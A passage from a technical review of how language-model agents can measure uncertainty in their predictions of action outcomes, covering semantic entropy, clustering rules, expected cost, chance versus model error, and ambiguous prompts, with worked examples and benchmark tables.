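Putting all answers linked by a chain of matches into one cluster would remove the dependence on order, but a long enough chain could put $10 and $100 together. Requiring every pair in a cluster to match allows two equally good groupings, because the $14 answers could join either cluster. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) encounters the same problem and resorts to labelling items one at a time. In general, finding the smallest number of clusters that respects a tolerance is NP-hard, according to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so no known method does it quickly in every case.

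That thesis restores transitivity with fixed buckets. If the buckets run from $10 up to $15 and from $15 up to $20, the fees always split 7-3, regardless of order. Costs in the same bucket still differ by less than the tolerance, and the number of clusters is at most 2^|A| times the minimum, where |A| is the number of choices. The drawback is that the bucket edges are arbitrary, so $14.99 and $15.01 land in different buckets. If this matters, a graded score such as von Neumann entropy avoids clusters. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that graded similarity only has to be symmetric.

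Semantic entropy has a milder form of the same problem. Wang and Holmes point out that a model's estimates of two-way entailment may not be transitive, even though the logical relation is.

### Ways to apply the rule

Exact comparison is the most dependable method when outcomes are structured. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents in business workflows, compares the final database with a correct copy in all 507 cases and lists every field that differs. This also catches unwanted additions, such as a duplicate record. In 30 of the cases, the test also uses a written criterion for the agent's final message, which the database comparison can't check.

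An exact comparison is too strict unless someone lists the differences to ignore. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a system that generates training tasks for agents, compares the changes each run made to the starting state, so that a randomly generated identifier doesn't make two equivalent runs look different.

These systems compare real outcomes. Software can compare predictions in the same way only if it makes the model fill in the same fields. Ko and colleagues' world model already does this for machine-learning programs, predicting an exception type from a list of 82 classes, then the terminal output, a validation score and a flag for the submission file. An agent deciding whether to debug a program could compare only the exception types. To choose between two working programs, it could treat validation scores within a set tolerance as the same.

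Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proposes a semantic map for free-text predictions. The map is a function, fixed before testing, that assigns every possible answer to one of a short list of relevant states or to a leftover category. In a medical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a harmless rewording of the prompt, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the map assigns both phrases to the state "urgent", whose probability stays at 0.60. Because each answer goes to exactly one state, the clusters of answers are always well defined.

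For the mv command, the states could be "files readable at archive/reports" and "files not readable there". A prediction that "the command finishes without an error" would go to the leftover category because it doesn't specify where the folder ends up. The size of that category indicates how much errors could affect the results. Dixon proves that when the listed states cover 80% of the probability, errors of 0.03 in the grouping and the phrase probabilities can shift the final state probabilities by at most 0.075 in total. If the listed states cover only 20%, the bound rises to 0.30. Dixon also warns that two defensible maps can give different results for the same model, and treats the grouped probabilities as raw measurements that still need calibration.

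A program can check whether the later steps still work instead of listing the relevant states. It would build each predicted outcome in a scratch directory, run the rest of the plan there, and group the outcomes by whether the plan succeeded. This is close to the standard Lin and colleagues recommend for agents in general, which is to ask whether a wrong step now would change the final result. A weak test of success can miss a failure, though. If mv fails because "archive" already holds a non-empty "reports" folder, a test that only checks whether archive/reports exists would still pass, and the agent would then read the wrong files.

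The most flexible option is to ask a language model to judge each pair. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) includes a typical prompt, which asks whether two answers mean the same thing given the question. One of its examples marks "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as different birthplaces. They should count as different for an agent booking a flight, but as the same for an agent that only needs a time zone. A prompt for decision-relevant equivalence would therefore state the pending decision and ask whether the agent should do the same thing after both outcomes. Model judges can also compare whole runs of an agent.

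Such judges make mistakes. When McCabe and colleagues compared automatic clusters with a human annotator's, a language model that judged entailment agreed with the annotator on roughly four pairs in five, and embedding-based clustering did about as well. Errors on one pair in five could easily make a unanimous set of predictions look split, so it seems best to use exact fields wherever they exist and keep the judge for text that no field or map can handle.

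### Entropy and expected cost

Even with the right clusters, entropy measures only how the samples are divided among them, regardless of what the clusters contain. A 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of disaster has an entropy of 0.47 bits, the same as a 10% chance of success with a 90% chance of disaster.

Rare catastrophes show the problem most clearly. The table compares three actions, with costs in arbitrary units.

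| Predicted outcomes | Entropy | Expected cost | Variance of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% no cost, 1% cost of 10,000 | 0.08 bits | 100 | 990,000 |
| 50% no cost, 50% cost of 2 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Certain cost of 100 | 0 bits | 100 | 0 |

A gate based on entropy would let the first action through and stop the second. Expected loss ranks the first as worse than the second, but it cannot distinguish the first from the third, which has no uncertainty to investigate. Variance distinguishes those two because it is enormous for the first and zero for the third. However, it also rises as much for a surprisingly good result as for an equally surprising bad one.

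*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) connects these measures. It defines uncertainty as the expected cost of the best available choice:

h(p) = min_a Σ_o p(o) L(a, o)

If the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the task is to state a probability for each outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, h is the entropy. If the task is to name the outcome and every wrong answer has a loss of 1, h is one minus the agreement share, or 0.4 for the original mv predictions. Two agents with different decisions to make therefore have good reason to use different measures on the same samples. Wang and Holmes apply the same idea to text, with a loss based on how similar an answer is to a correct one. They caution that their measure may not beat cruder ones if the model's probabilities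 are badly wrong.

The formula is more useful for a gate if L measures regret, which is how much worse a choice is than the best choice for that outcome. Then h is zero whenever one choice is best under every predicted outcome, which is also when the best-choice rule puts all the samples in one cluster. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) makes the related point that a learner can be sure of the right decision while the outcome is still highly uncertain.

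When the samples do split, regret depends on the stakes, but the entropy is 0.97 bits whatever the stakes are. Suppose stopping to look after the mv command has a loss of 1 unit, and going on when the files are elsewhere has a loss of c. Going on has an expected loss of 0.4c, so the agent should stop if c is more than 2.5. If the only result is a harmless "file not found" message, c may be below 2.5, but it would be far higher if a later step overwrote the wrong files.

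Expected cost is harder to estimate from a few samples. An outcome with a probability of 1% is missing from ten samples about 90% of the time, and the estimated cost of the first action in the table is then 0. If the outcome appears once, the estimate is 1,000, ten times the true figure. An entropy estimate from ten samples leaves the outcome out just as often. Searching deliberately for harmful outcomes, and weighting each by its probability as Aichberger and colleagues' method does, would probably help more than changing the formula.

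### Blind spots in the rule

One objection is that the agent must already know what matters. In the first mv decision, the agent cared only about lost files, so all ten samples merged and the entropy was 0. But suppose a nightly backup script reads the folder at its old path. The script breaks if the command succeeds and keeps working if it fails. The samples disagreed about whether the command would succeed, and semantic entropy would still have been 1.30 bits, but the rule discarded this disagreement because nobody had told the agent about the script.

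I think this objection is serious, but it applies to every rule to some degree.

The filter Frias audited compared wording without reference to any decision, and it missed changed quantities. The differences a decision rule misses are worse in one respect, because they tend to be ones the agent has also misunderstood. If the user wanted the folder copied but the agent believes they wanted it moved, the agent's rule will also ignore whether the original survives.

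Losing information can also hurt performance suddenly. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated taxi had to complete a trip while the program merged more and more of its states. Performance held up when the tolerance for merging states was small, then dropped sharply as it grew. The thesis attributes this drop to the loss of information critical to reaching the goal.

Agents can identify some of what matters themselves. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) has an agent write down, before each action, the open questions whose answers could change what it does next. In a text-based household and a simulated shop, training on those questions worked better than training on the full next observation. This is evidence that the questions are useful, but they can still be incomplete, because an agent that has no information about the backup script won't write a question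 about it.

A safer design lists the differences the program may ignore and treats all others as relevant. Forgetting to list something then causes a false alarm, whereas an omission from a list of relevant facts causes the program to miss a relevant difference. *One Success Isn't Reliability* takes the safer approach by counting any unexpected change to the database as an error. Dixon's leftover category gives partial protection because it collects answers that fit none of the listed states, but it doesn't help when an answer fits a listed state and also mentions an unforeseen harm.

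The agent can also compute the entropy under both rules from the same samples, though this requires a second round of comparisons. If each decision cluster combines one or more whole meaning clusters, the difference between the two entropies is exactly the disagreement that the decision rule ignored. For the first mv decision, this difference is the full 1.30 bits. A large difference before an irreversible action is a good reason to have a person or another model read one sample from each of the merged clusters.

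## What disagreement can and cannot prove about an error

An agent's samples may predict different outcomes even when its software groups them by the right rule. The model may be wrong, or the action may have more than one possible outcome. For example, a request to an overloaded server sometimes succeeds and sometimes times out, and a good world model should predict both.

Tomov and colleagues showed that if only one outcome is possible, high entropy guarantees that the model is wrong to some degree. They also showed that entropy alone guarantees nothing about the model's error when chance helps decide the outcome.

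### Chance and model error

The theory starts from the split of cross-entropy into chance and model error. For an action with K possible outcomes, let p*_i be the true probability of outcome i and p_i the model's. The penalty when outcome i happens is −log p_i, and the average penalty splits as follows:

−Σ_i p*_i log p_i = −Σ_i p*_i log p*_i + Σ_i p*_i log(p*_i / p_i)

The first sum on the right is H(p*), which measures chance, and the second is KL(p* ‖ p), the model error. With base-2 logarithms, all three quantities are in bits. Tomov and colleagues assume that the model is flexible enough to represent p*, so training could in principle reduce the error to zero.

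How much variation counts as chance depends on what information the prompt includes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* gives the example of two classes that overlap on one feature but may separate when another is added. Similarly, a server may seem to fail at random until an engineer notices that every failed request went to the same broken machine. If the prompt then identifies the machine handling the request, the outcome no longer depends on chance, and a model whose sampled answers still split evenly between success and failure is making an error.

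### When only one outcome is possible

Some actions, such as running a program with no random inputs on a known file system, have a single possible outcome. For these actions, H(p*) is zero, and the model error is −log p(y*), where y* is the true outcome.

High entropy now forces a high error. The model's entropy can be high only if its probability is spread out, so no outcome can have a very high probability, including the true one. Let α be the largest probability that any outcome can have when the entropy is at least δ. Theorem 3.1 states that the model error is at least −log α. For a given α, entropy is highest when the other K − 1 outcomes share the remaining probability equally, so α is the solution of

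δ = −α log α − (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(K − 1))

The mv samples had an entropy of 1.30 bits over three outcomes. This gives an α of about 0.64 and a model error of at least 0.64 bits, whichever outcome is the true one. The actual error is 0.74 bits if the folder ends up inside "archive" and 3.32 bits if the command fails. For the same entropy, the minimum error falls as the number of possible outcomes grows, to about 0.30 bits with ten outcomes.

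The most common prediction can be right even when the model error is high. If the folder ends up inside "archive", six of the ten samples are right, and the error measures only how much probability the model gave to the alternatives.

Low entropy guarantees less, because all ten samples can agree on the same wrong outcome. Theorem 3.2 therefore concerns averages. Let γ be the smallest probability that the top outcome can have when the entropy is at most δ, for a threshold δ of no more than one bit. If the top outcome is the true one, the model error is at most −log γ. If not, the error is at least −log(1 − γ), which is large when γ is close to 1. A model with a low average loss L̄ can't make many such expensive mistakes, so

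Pr(error ≤ −log γ | entropy ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L̄ / (−log(1 − γ) × Pr(entropy ≤ δ))

For example, a threshold of 0.29 bits corresponds to a γ of 0.95, and each confident mistake then has a loss of at least 4.32 bits. If 80% of predictions fall below the threshold and the average loss is 0.5 bits, at least 85% of the low-entropy predictions are right. If the average loss is 2 bits instead, the guaranteed share falls to 42%. If the average loss is 0.5 bits but only 10% of predictions fall below the threshold, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

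The average loss has to be measured in situations like those the agent now faces. A good record on common Linux commands does not guarantee that a model will be right about an unfamiliar tool, and it may be confidently wrong.

### When chance decides the outcome

Suppose a model predicts the outcome of a request to a server, and its samples split evenly between "succeeds" and "times out". We can't tell from this split whether the model's distribution is wrong. If the server times out half the time, the distribution is exactly right and the error is zero, but if the server always succeeds, the error is −log₂ 0.5, or one bit.

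Proposition 3.3 generalizes this example to any model distribution p over K outcomes. If the true distribution equals p, the error is zero. If the true distribution instead puts all its probability on the outcome that is least likely under p, the error is at least log K, because p gives that outcome a probability of at most 1/K. Any score computed only from p, including entropy and the agreement share, has the same value in both cases and therefore cannot distinguish them.

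Even when only one outcome is possible, the same split among sampled predictions can occur with different amounts of error, as the mv figures show. In that case, any split means the error is above zero. When the outcome depends on chance, a split can occur even with zero error.

Low entropy becomes just as hard to interpret. The table gives the model error for two forecasts about the server.

| True behaviour of the server | Model predicts 50% success | Model predicts 99% success |
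|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |
| Fails half the time | 0 bits | 2.33 bits |

The forecast with lower entropy has the smaller error for the reliable server but the larger error for the unreliable one. Tomov and colleagues note that if the true distribution were known to be nearly uniform, low entropy would be the warning sign instead of high entropy. The difficulty is not knowing how much the outcome depends on chance.

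Agents often know roughly how much an outcome depends on chance. The result of a file command hardly does, so it seems reasonable to treat disagreement among sampled predictions as a sign of model error. It seems reasonable not to draw that conclusion about a request to a busy server, because its result does depend on chance.

Disagreement also remains useful for planning, since even an exactly right 50% forecast is a reason to prepare a retry. However, the proposition rules out using disagreement to decide whether further research would help. Reading the server's documentation may correct a model error, but it won't make a random failure predictable.

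### Tests on questions with several valid answers

Testing the theory requires questions with known answer distributions. Tomov and colleagues built two sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, from existing collections of questions with several valid answers. A language model rewrote each question to ask for only one answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

They estimated p* by counting how often English Wikipedia states each answer. They searched for passages containing both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer, then used another language model to check that each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The final sets contain 468 questions for MAQA* and 2,553 for AmbigQA*.

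The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Semantic entropy used 30 samples per question. The comparison also included a method that weights tokens and answers by their relevance to the meaning, and iterative prompting, which measures how easily a suggested answer in the prompt changes the model's reply. Probes, small predictors that take a model's internal activations as input, were trained to estimate the error directly.

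Each score in the table is the chance that a method correctly ranks two questions by model error. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges show the lowest and highest results across models.

| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.49–0.56 |
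| Relevance weighting | 0.73–0.86 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.65 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

Every method did much worse on MAQA*, and several were barely better than guessing. Tomov and colleagues attribute the higher scores on AmbigQA* largely to questions whose true answer distribution has almost no entropy. On the questions with the most entropy, many methods ranked larger errors below smaller ones, as one would expect from the server table.

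The contrast was sharper in larger models. Semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 with the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.93 with the 27-billion one, but its score on MAQA* fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Small models often don't know any valid answer and reply almost arbitrarily, so their high entropy comes with high error. A large model's answers may vary because it knows several valid ones.

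### Word counts as the true distribution

The weakest assumption in these experiments is that Wikipedia counts give the right answer distribution. When the question asks for a princess in *Frozen*, the counts are 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the target is to answer "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33%. A model that always says "Elsa" is never wrong, but the benchmark gives it an error of about 1.3 bits. This "model error" partly measures how far the model's answers differ from how often people write about each princess.

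Tomov and colleagues defend the counts by arguing that a model's answer probabilities tend to follow the frequency of facts in its training text. They also recounted with two other text collections and found similar distributions. When they allowed for uncertainty in the counts, the methods scored slightly worse. These checks show that the counts are stable, but not that a good model should match them. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach this distribution with unlimited data.

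Outcome predictions have a firmer standard than trivia answers. If an engineer sends the same request to a server a thousand times and 300 requests fail, 30% is a reasonable estimate of the true probability of failure, and a model that always predicts success misses a real risk. The mathematical result therefore applies more cleanly to actions than to trivia. The benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of how badly disagreement performs on outcome predictions.

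The results also depend on what the score is used to predict. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) counted an answer as right if it matched any valid reference. With Qwen3-14B, an error predictor based on semantic entropy scored 0.42 on AmbigQA and 0.64 on TriviaQA, on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect), so having several valid answers weakened the signal but did not eliminate it. Iterative prompting scored only 0.01 on AmbigQA, although it was designed for questions with several answers.

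Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite a contrary finding from the original MAQA study, which reported that entropy and consistency remained robust. Tomov and colleagues point out that the MAQA study asked models to list all the valid answers at once. A model that knows all of them could give the same list in every sample, even though several answers are valid.

### Ensembles and internal states

An ensemble is a group of models that make the same prediction. Researchers often estimate its model error by mutual information:

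MI = H(p̄) − average of H(p_θ)

Here p_θ is one member's distribution and p̄ is the average over all members. MI is high when each member is confident but they disagree. MI never exceeds H(p̄), so high MI means high entropy. If only one outcome is possible, Theorem 3.1 then guarantees a high error.

Disagreement between the models in an ensemble also doesn't prove an error when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose one model is certain that the request will succeed and another is certain that it will time out. MI is one bit, the maximum for two outcomes. But if the request times out half the time, the average of the two forecasts is exactly right. Tomov and colleagues prove a general version as Proposition 3.4, and in their experiments the ensemble was one of the best methods on TriviaQA but performed about as well as guessing on MAQA*.

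The server example makes ensembles look slightly less useful than they are. Each of the two models is badly wrong on its own, because it gives no probability to something that happens half the time, so disagreement between models can still be a good reason to distrust any one of them. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five models and found that disagreement between them was most informative for tasks with a unique correct answer, which fits the theory.

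Agreement within an ensemble can mislead too. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) trained eight networks to predict how people would label ambiguous images. The ensemble estimated its squared error at 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the actual error rose to 0.148 while the estimate stayed at 0.014.

Drawing more samples from one model doesn't create an ensemble. Lin and colleagues point out that with only one model, mutual information is zero by definition, so the formula attributes all the uncertainty to chance even when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

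Proposition 3.3 covers only scores computed from the model's output distribution, so internal activations could contain more information. Tomov and colleagues found little of it using probes, which scored at most 0.65 when several answers were valid. Lin and colleagues are more optimistic because small probes in other work separated unanswerable questions from those a larger model could answer. But *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) cautions that the tokens that leave even the large model uncertain include some that it has merely not learned to predict.

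### Samples that hide the role of chance

A model may also represent an outcome as depending on chance even though its samples agree. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of the instruction-following models fell to zero on most questions, even when several answers were valid.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models in 1,024 separate requests to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who targeted the least-inspected server would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75% under equal inspection. The models' written reasoning showed a good understanding of the distributions they failed to sample from.

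Gu and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models worse at choosing at random. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, whereas the base version gave each digit between 5% and 14%. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), ten of eleven models failed every test when each sample came from a separate request.

These prompts were requests for random choices. When the prompt is instead a question about what a command will do, a model can reasonably name the most likely outcome every time. Agreement among samples is therefore poor evidence that chance plays no part in the outcome. For example, ten samples might all predict success for a server even if the same model, when asked for a probability, would estimate that the server fails 30% of the time.

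### Exact probabilities and repeated outcomes

ProbabilityBench does not use word counts because Dai and colleagues can calculate the true probabilities in their invented worlds. They tested sixteen models on paper acceptances, loan defaults and audits for secret messages between AI systems. In the paper and loan worlds, they can also vary missing information and residual chance separately. When a peer-review memo shows every listed factor, the best possible forecaster is still wrong 3.4% of the time, because the decision also depends on a random adjustment not shown in the memo. Also hiding the paper's novelty raises the error rate to 9.1%.

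Labelled examples did not reliably reduce the model error. As the number of examples grew from zero to 50, the peer-review error (in natural logarithms) fell from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a model built to return probabilities, but rose from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Dai and colleagues scored the probabilities that the models reported, so their results don't show how well sampling disagreement would predict error. A direct test would be to sample yes-or-no predictions for each memo and check whether the model's error is larger on memos with higher entropy.

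Another approach is to change the training data. Johnson and colleagues train a model on pairs of independent real outcomes for the same input, then let it see one outcome before it predicts the other. If the model already knows the true probabilities, the first outcome adds nothing. If it doesn't, the first outcome should change its forecast. For an outcome y, the estimated squared error is

V = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

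where p(y | y) is the predicted probability of y after the model has seen y happen once. Suppose a model gives the server a 50% chance of success. If it knows that each request is a fair coin toss, seeing one success leaves the forecast at 50% and V is zero. If the server is either always up or always down and the model can't tell which, seeing one success should raise the forecast to 100%. V is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability of 0 or 1. Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals the expected squared error if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated.

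Another test of the method used a simulated frozen lake. A model learned to imitate experts who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model's input showed the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected the risky shortcuts across the lake and chose a safe path.

The main practical obstacle is collecting the pairs of outcomes. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model trained with only one observed outcome per input can't separate chance from its own error this way. Ordinary agent logs record only one outcome for each action, but software that can restore a snapshot could run the same action twice from the same state. The two runs would have to be independent given the situation in the prompt. Two requests sent a second apart to an overloaded server may fail for the same temporary reason, and the method would then count some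 of the chance as model error.

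## Disagreement caused by unclear wording

Samples can disagree even when the model knows how an action works and the outcome doesn't depend on chance, because the prompt may not make clear which action or situation it describes. Researchers call this ambiguity, but they also use that word for harmless differences in phrasing, so this section separates three cases.

### Rewordings, readings and missing facts

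Two samples may word the same prediction differently, as in "The folder is now inside archive" and "archive now contains reports". Clustering groups these samples by meaning before a program computes the entropy, so the difference in wording doesn't affect the result.

A request may also have several meanings. A user who tells an agent to "archive the reports" may want the folder moved into "archive" or compressed into a single file, and only the user knows which. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who asks for a later flight. An agent that looks up the available flights but never asks what "later" means books the wrong one.

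Finally, the prompt may leave out facts that determine the outcome. Shell syntax gives the command "mv reports archive" only one reading, but its effect depends on whether "archive" exists and what it is. If the prompt adds that "archive" is an empty folder, the 6-3-1 split may become ten predictions of "inside", though the samples may still disagree if the model doesn't know how mv works.

Shell commands often depend on facts that the command line doesn't show. In *Caruca*, Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025) give the example of rm, which deletes a file but reports an error and deletes nothing if the path is a folder or doesn't exist. Their program, which works out what commands do by running them, generated about 8.7 million combinations of arguments and file-system states for rm alone. A prompt for a terminal world model in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) lists the working directory,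 environment variables and file system as "implicit state". *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that when a program branches on a condition the model can't see, the model can't compute the next state and has to keep a distribution over several possible states.

### Same screen, different outcome

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) directly tests how missing facts affect predictions of what an action will do. Its benchmark contains 800 pairs of situations from real Android apps. In both situations of a pair, the world model gets the same screen and the same next action, but something off screen differs and changes the outcome. For example, the clipboard may hold different text, so "paste" produces different results. Other pairs differ in a file's location, a list's order or a timer's deadline.

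A model that receives only the screen and the action has to make the same prediction for both situations. If they are equally likely, the smallest average error it can achieve is

½ KL(P_A ‖ P̄) + ½ KL(P_B ‖ P̄)

where P_A and P_B are the true outcome distributions in the two situations and P̄ is their average. When each situation has one certain outcome, the best prediction gives each outcome 50%, and the error is one bit. A larger model can't reduce it. Samples from this ideal model would split evenly, and the split would reflect a gap in the prompt.

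Existing world models failed to distinguish the paired situations when given only the screen. Adding the full interaction history, which contained the evidence, helped only a little. Stating the hidden fact explicitly restored most of the missing ability, so having a fact somewhere in the prompt isn't enough. The benchmark measures whether predictions are right, not how often repeated samples would disagree.

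### Questions labelled by cause

Researchers have compared the causes of disagreement in more detail for question answering, though their findings may not carry over fully to actions. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential information, as in "When was that building constructed?" GPT-5 drafted the questions, and annotators checked and often rewrote them.

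The experiments covered sixteen uncertainty methods and five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. A response to an underspecified question counted as correct only if it asked for clarification. Because no other response could be correct, Goloburda and colleagues mixed these questions with single-answer questions for scoring. The table shows average scores for four of the methods, from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect).

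| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and underspecified | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Number of clusters | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Similarity of samples to the main answer | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

On average, all sixteen methods did worse when the test included anything besides single-answer questions, but for two opposite reasons. One is that correct responses get higher uncertainty scores when a question has several valid answers. A model that picks among four correct answers with equal probability has an entropy of two bits, even though it is never wrong.

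Underspecified questions cause the opposite error because a model often settles on one reading and answers it consistently. Answers to these questions had lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers, so a threshold that catches ordinary mistakes would miss many of them. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the other two did so at most 3.5% of the time. The prompt's instruction to give only a short answer with no extra text probably contributed to this.

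The averages also hide a difference between models. On questions with several valid answers, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than before for Llama 3.1 8B and almost the same for Qwen 2.5 14B. The published averages imply that semantic entropy's score for the two strongest models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, fell from about 0.60 to about 0.25. This fits Tomov and colleagues' finding that larger models vary their answers because they have learned more valid ones. However, GPT-4.1 made only 44 mistakes on these questions, so the score for that model is imprecise.

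Unclear input can cause visible disagreement between a model's answers. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that translations of ambiguous sentences had higher semantic entropy than translations of clear ones with every model tested. The gap was smaller for models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this training makes models more likely to settle on one reading.

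### Using ambiguity to predict errors

An error detector might work better with information about which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this by training one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones. One version used a label to choose the predictor for each question. The other used a classifier to estimate the probability that the question was ambiguous, then blended the two predictors according to that probability. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale.

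| Questions and uncertainty score | No ambiguity information | Labels | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores combined | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

The labels improved semantic entropy modestly but added little when the predictor already had all six scores. The classifier often helped more than the labels it was trained to reproduce, even though its AUROC for detecting ambiguity was only 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label.

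The iterative prompting row suggests another explanation, because the labels slightly lowered the score there while the classifier nearly tripled it. The classifier uses other features of the model's answers, so its output probably contains information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity. The gains from labels are therefore better evidence of how much knowing about ambiguity helps.

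These tests also count an answer to any valid reading of the question as correct. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 levels in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance of error. Adding the ambiguity estimate reduced this to almost zero, which makes sense when either answer counts as correct. The reduction would be wrong if an agent's user meant only one of the two readings, because an answer to the other would mislead them.

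### A test that separates the causes

A program can separate these causes by changing the prompt in a controlled way:

1. Sample ten predictions from the original prompt.
2. Write several paraphrases that add no information, and sample ten predictions from each.
3. List the possible readings, or the possible values of a missing fact. Write a prompt that spells out each one, and sample ten predictions from each prompt.

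If predictions change from one paraphrase to another, the model is sensitive to wording that shouldn't matter. Small differences aren't evidence of this, though, because they can arise by chance. With five paraphrases, three possible outcomes and ten samples per paraphrase, random variation alone creates an apparent wording effect of about 0.12 bits when all the paraphrases have the same spread-out distribution over outcomes.

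Step 3 shows how much of the disagreement comes from the prompt. Let w_r be the probability of reading or situation r, and let H(Y | r) be the entropy of the predictions once the prompt spells it out. The entropy of all the predictions together, weighted by w_r, splits into two parts:

H(Y) = [H(Y) − Σ_r w_r H(Y | r)] + Σ_r w_r H(Y | r)

The part in brackets is the entropy between readings, and the last sum is the entropy within them. The bracketed part has the same formula as mutual information in an ensemble, but it averages over readings instead of models, so a high value suggests that the disagreement comes from the prompt's wording.

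For the mv command, suppose "archive" is an empty folder in 60% of the file systems where the agent works, doesn't exist in 30%, and is an ordinary file in 10%. Here are four ways the samples might come out, with entropies in bits:

| Model's behaviour | Empty folder | Doesn't exist | Ordinary file | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how mv works | 10 inside | 10 renamed | 10 fail | 1.30 | 0 |
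| Ignores the added fact | 6-3-1 | 6-3-1 | 6-3-1 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Sometimes confuses moving and renaming | 8 inside, 2 renamed | 2 inside, 8 renamed | 10 fail | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Always predicts "inside" | 10 inside | 10 inside | 10 inside | 0 | 0 |

The first two models could give the same 6-3-1 split in step 1. All the disagreement from the model that knows mv comes from the missing fact, so listing the directory would remove it. Listing the directory wouldn't change the disagreement from the model that ignores the added fact. That disagreement is model error, because mv has only one possible outcome in each situation. For a busy server, entropy within a situation could also come from chance.

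The test can also reveal a gap that ordinary sampling misses. Suppose all ten samples in step 1 predict "inside", but the predictions in step 3 match those of the model that correctly predicts what mv does. In step 1, the model treated "archive" as a folder, although nothing in the prompt supported this. The entropy from step 1 is zero, but the entropy between situations is 1.30 bits.

The result depends on the list of situations and their weights. If nobody lists the case where "archive" already holds a non-empty "reports" folder, the test can't detect that case's effect. For the model that knows mv, equal weights would raise the entropy between situations from 1.30 to 1.58 bits. The full test with five paraphrases takes 90 samples, or 40 without the paraphrases.

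### Measuring uncertainty over readings

Some recent methods measure disagreement among the readings without using answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) prompts a model to list clarified versions of a question, groups the versions that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. The method can also ask the model how likely each reading is. With the weights above, the mv command would score 1.30 bits before the model made any predictions.

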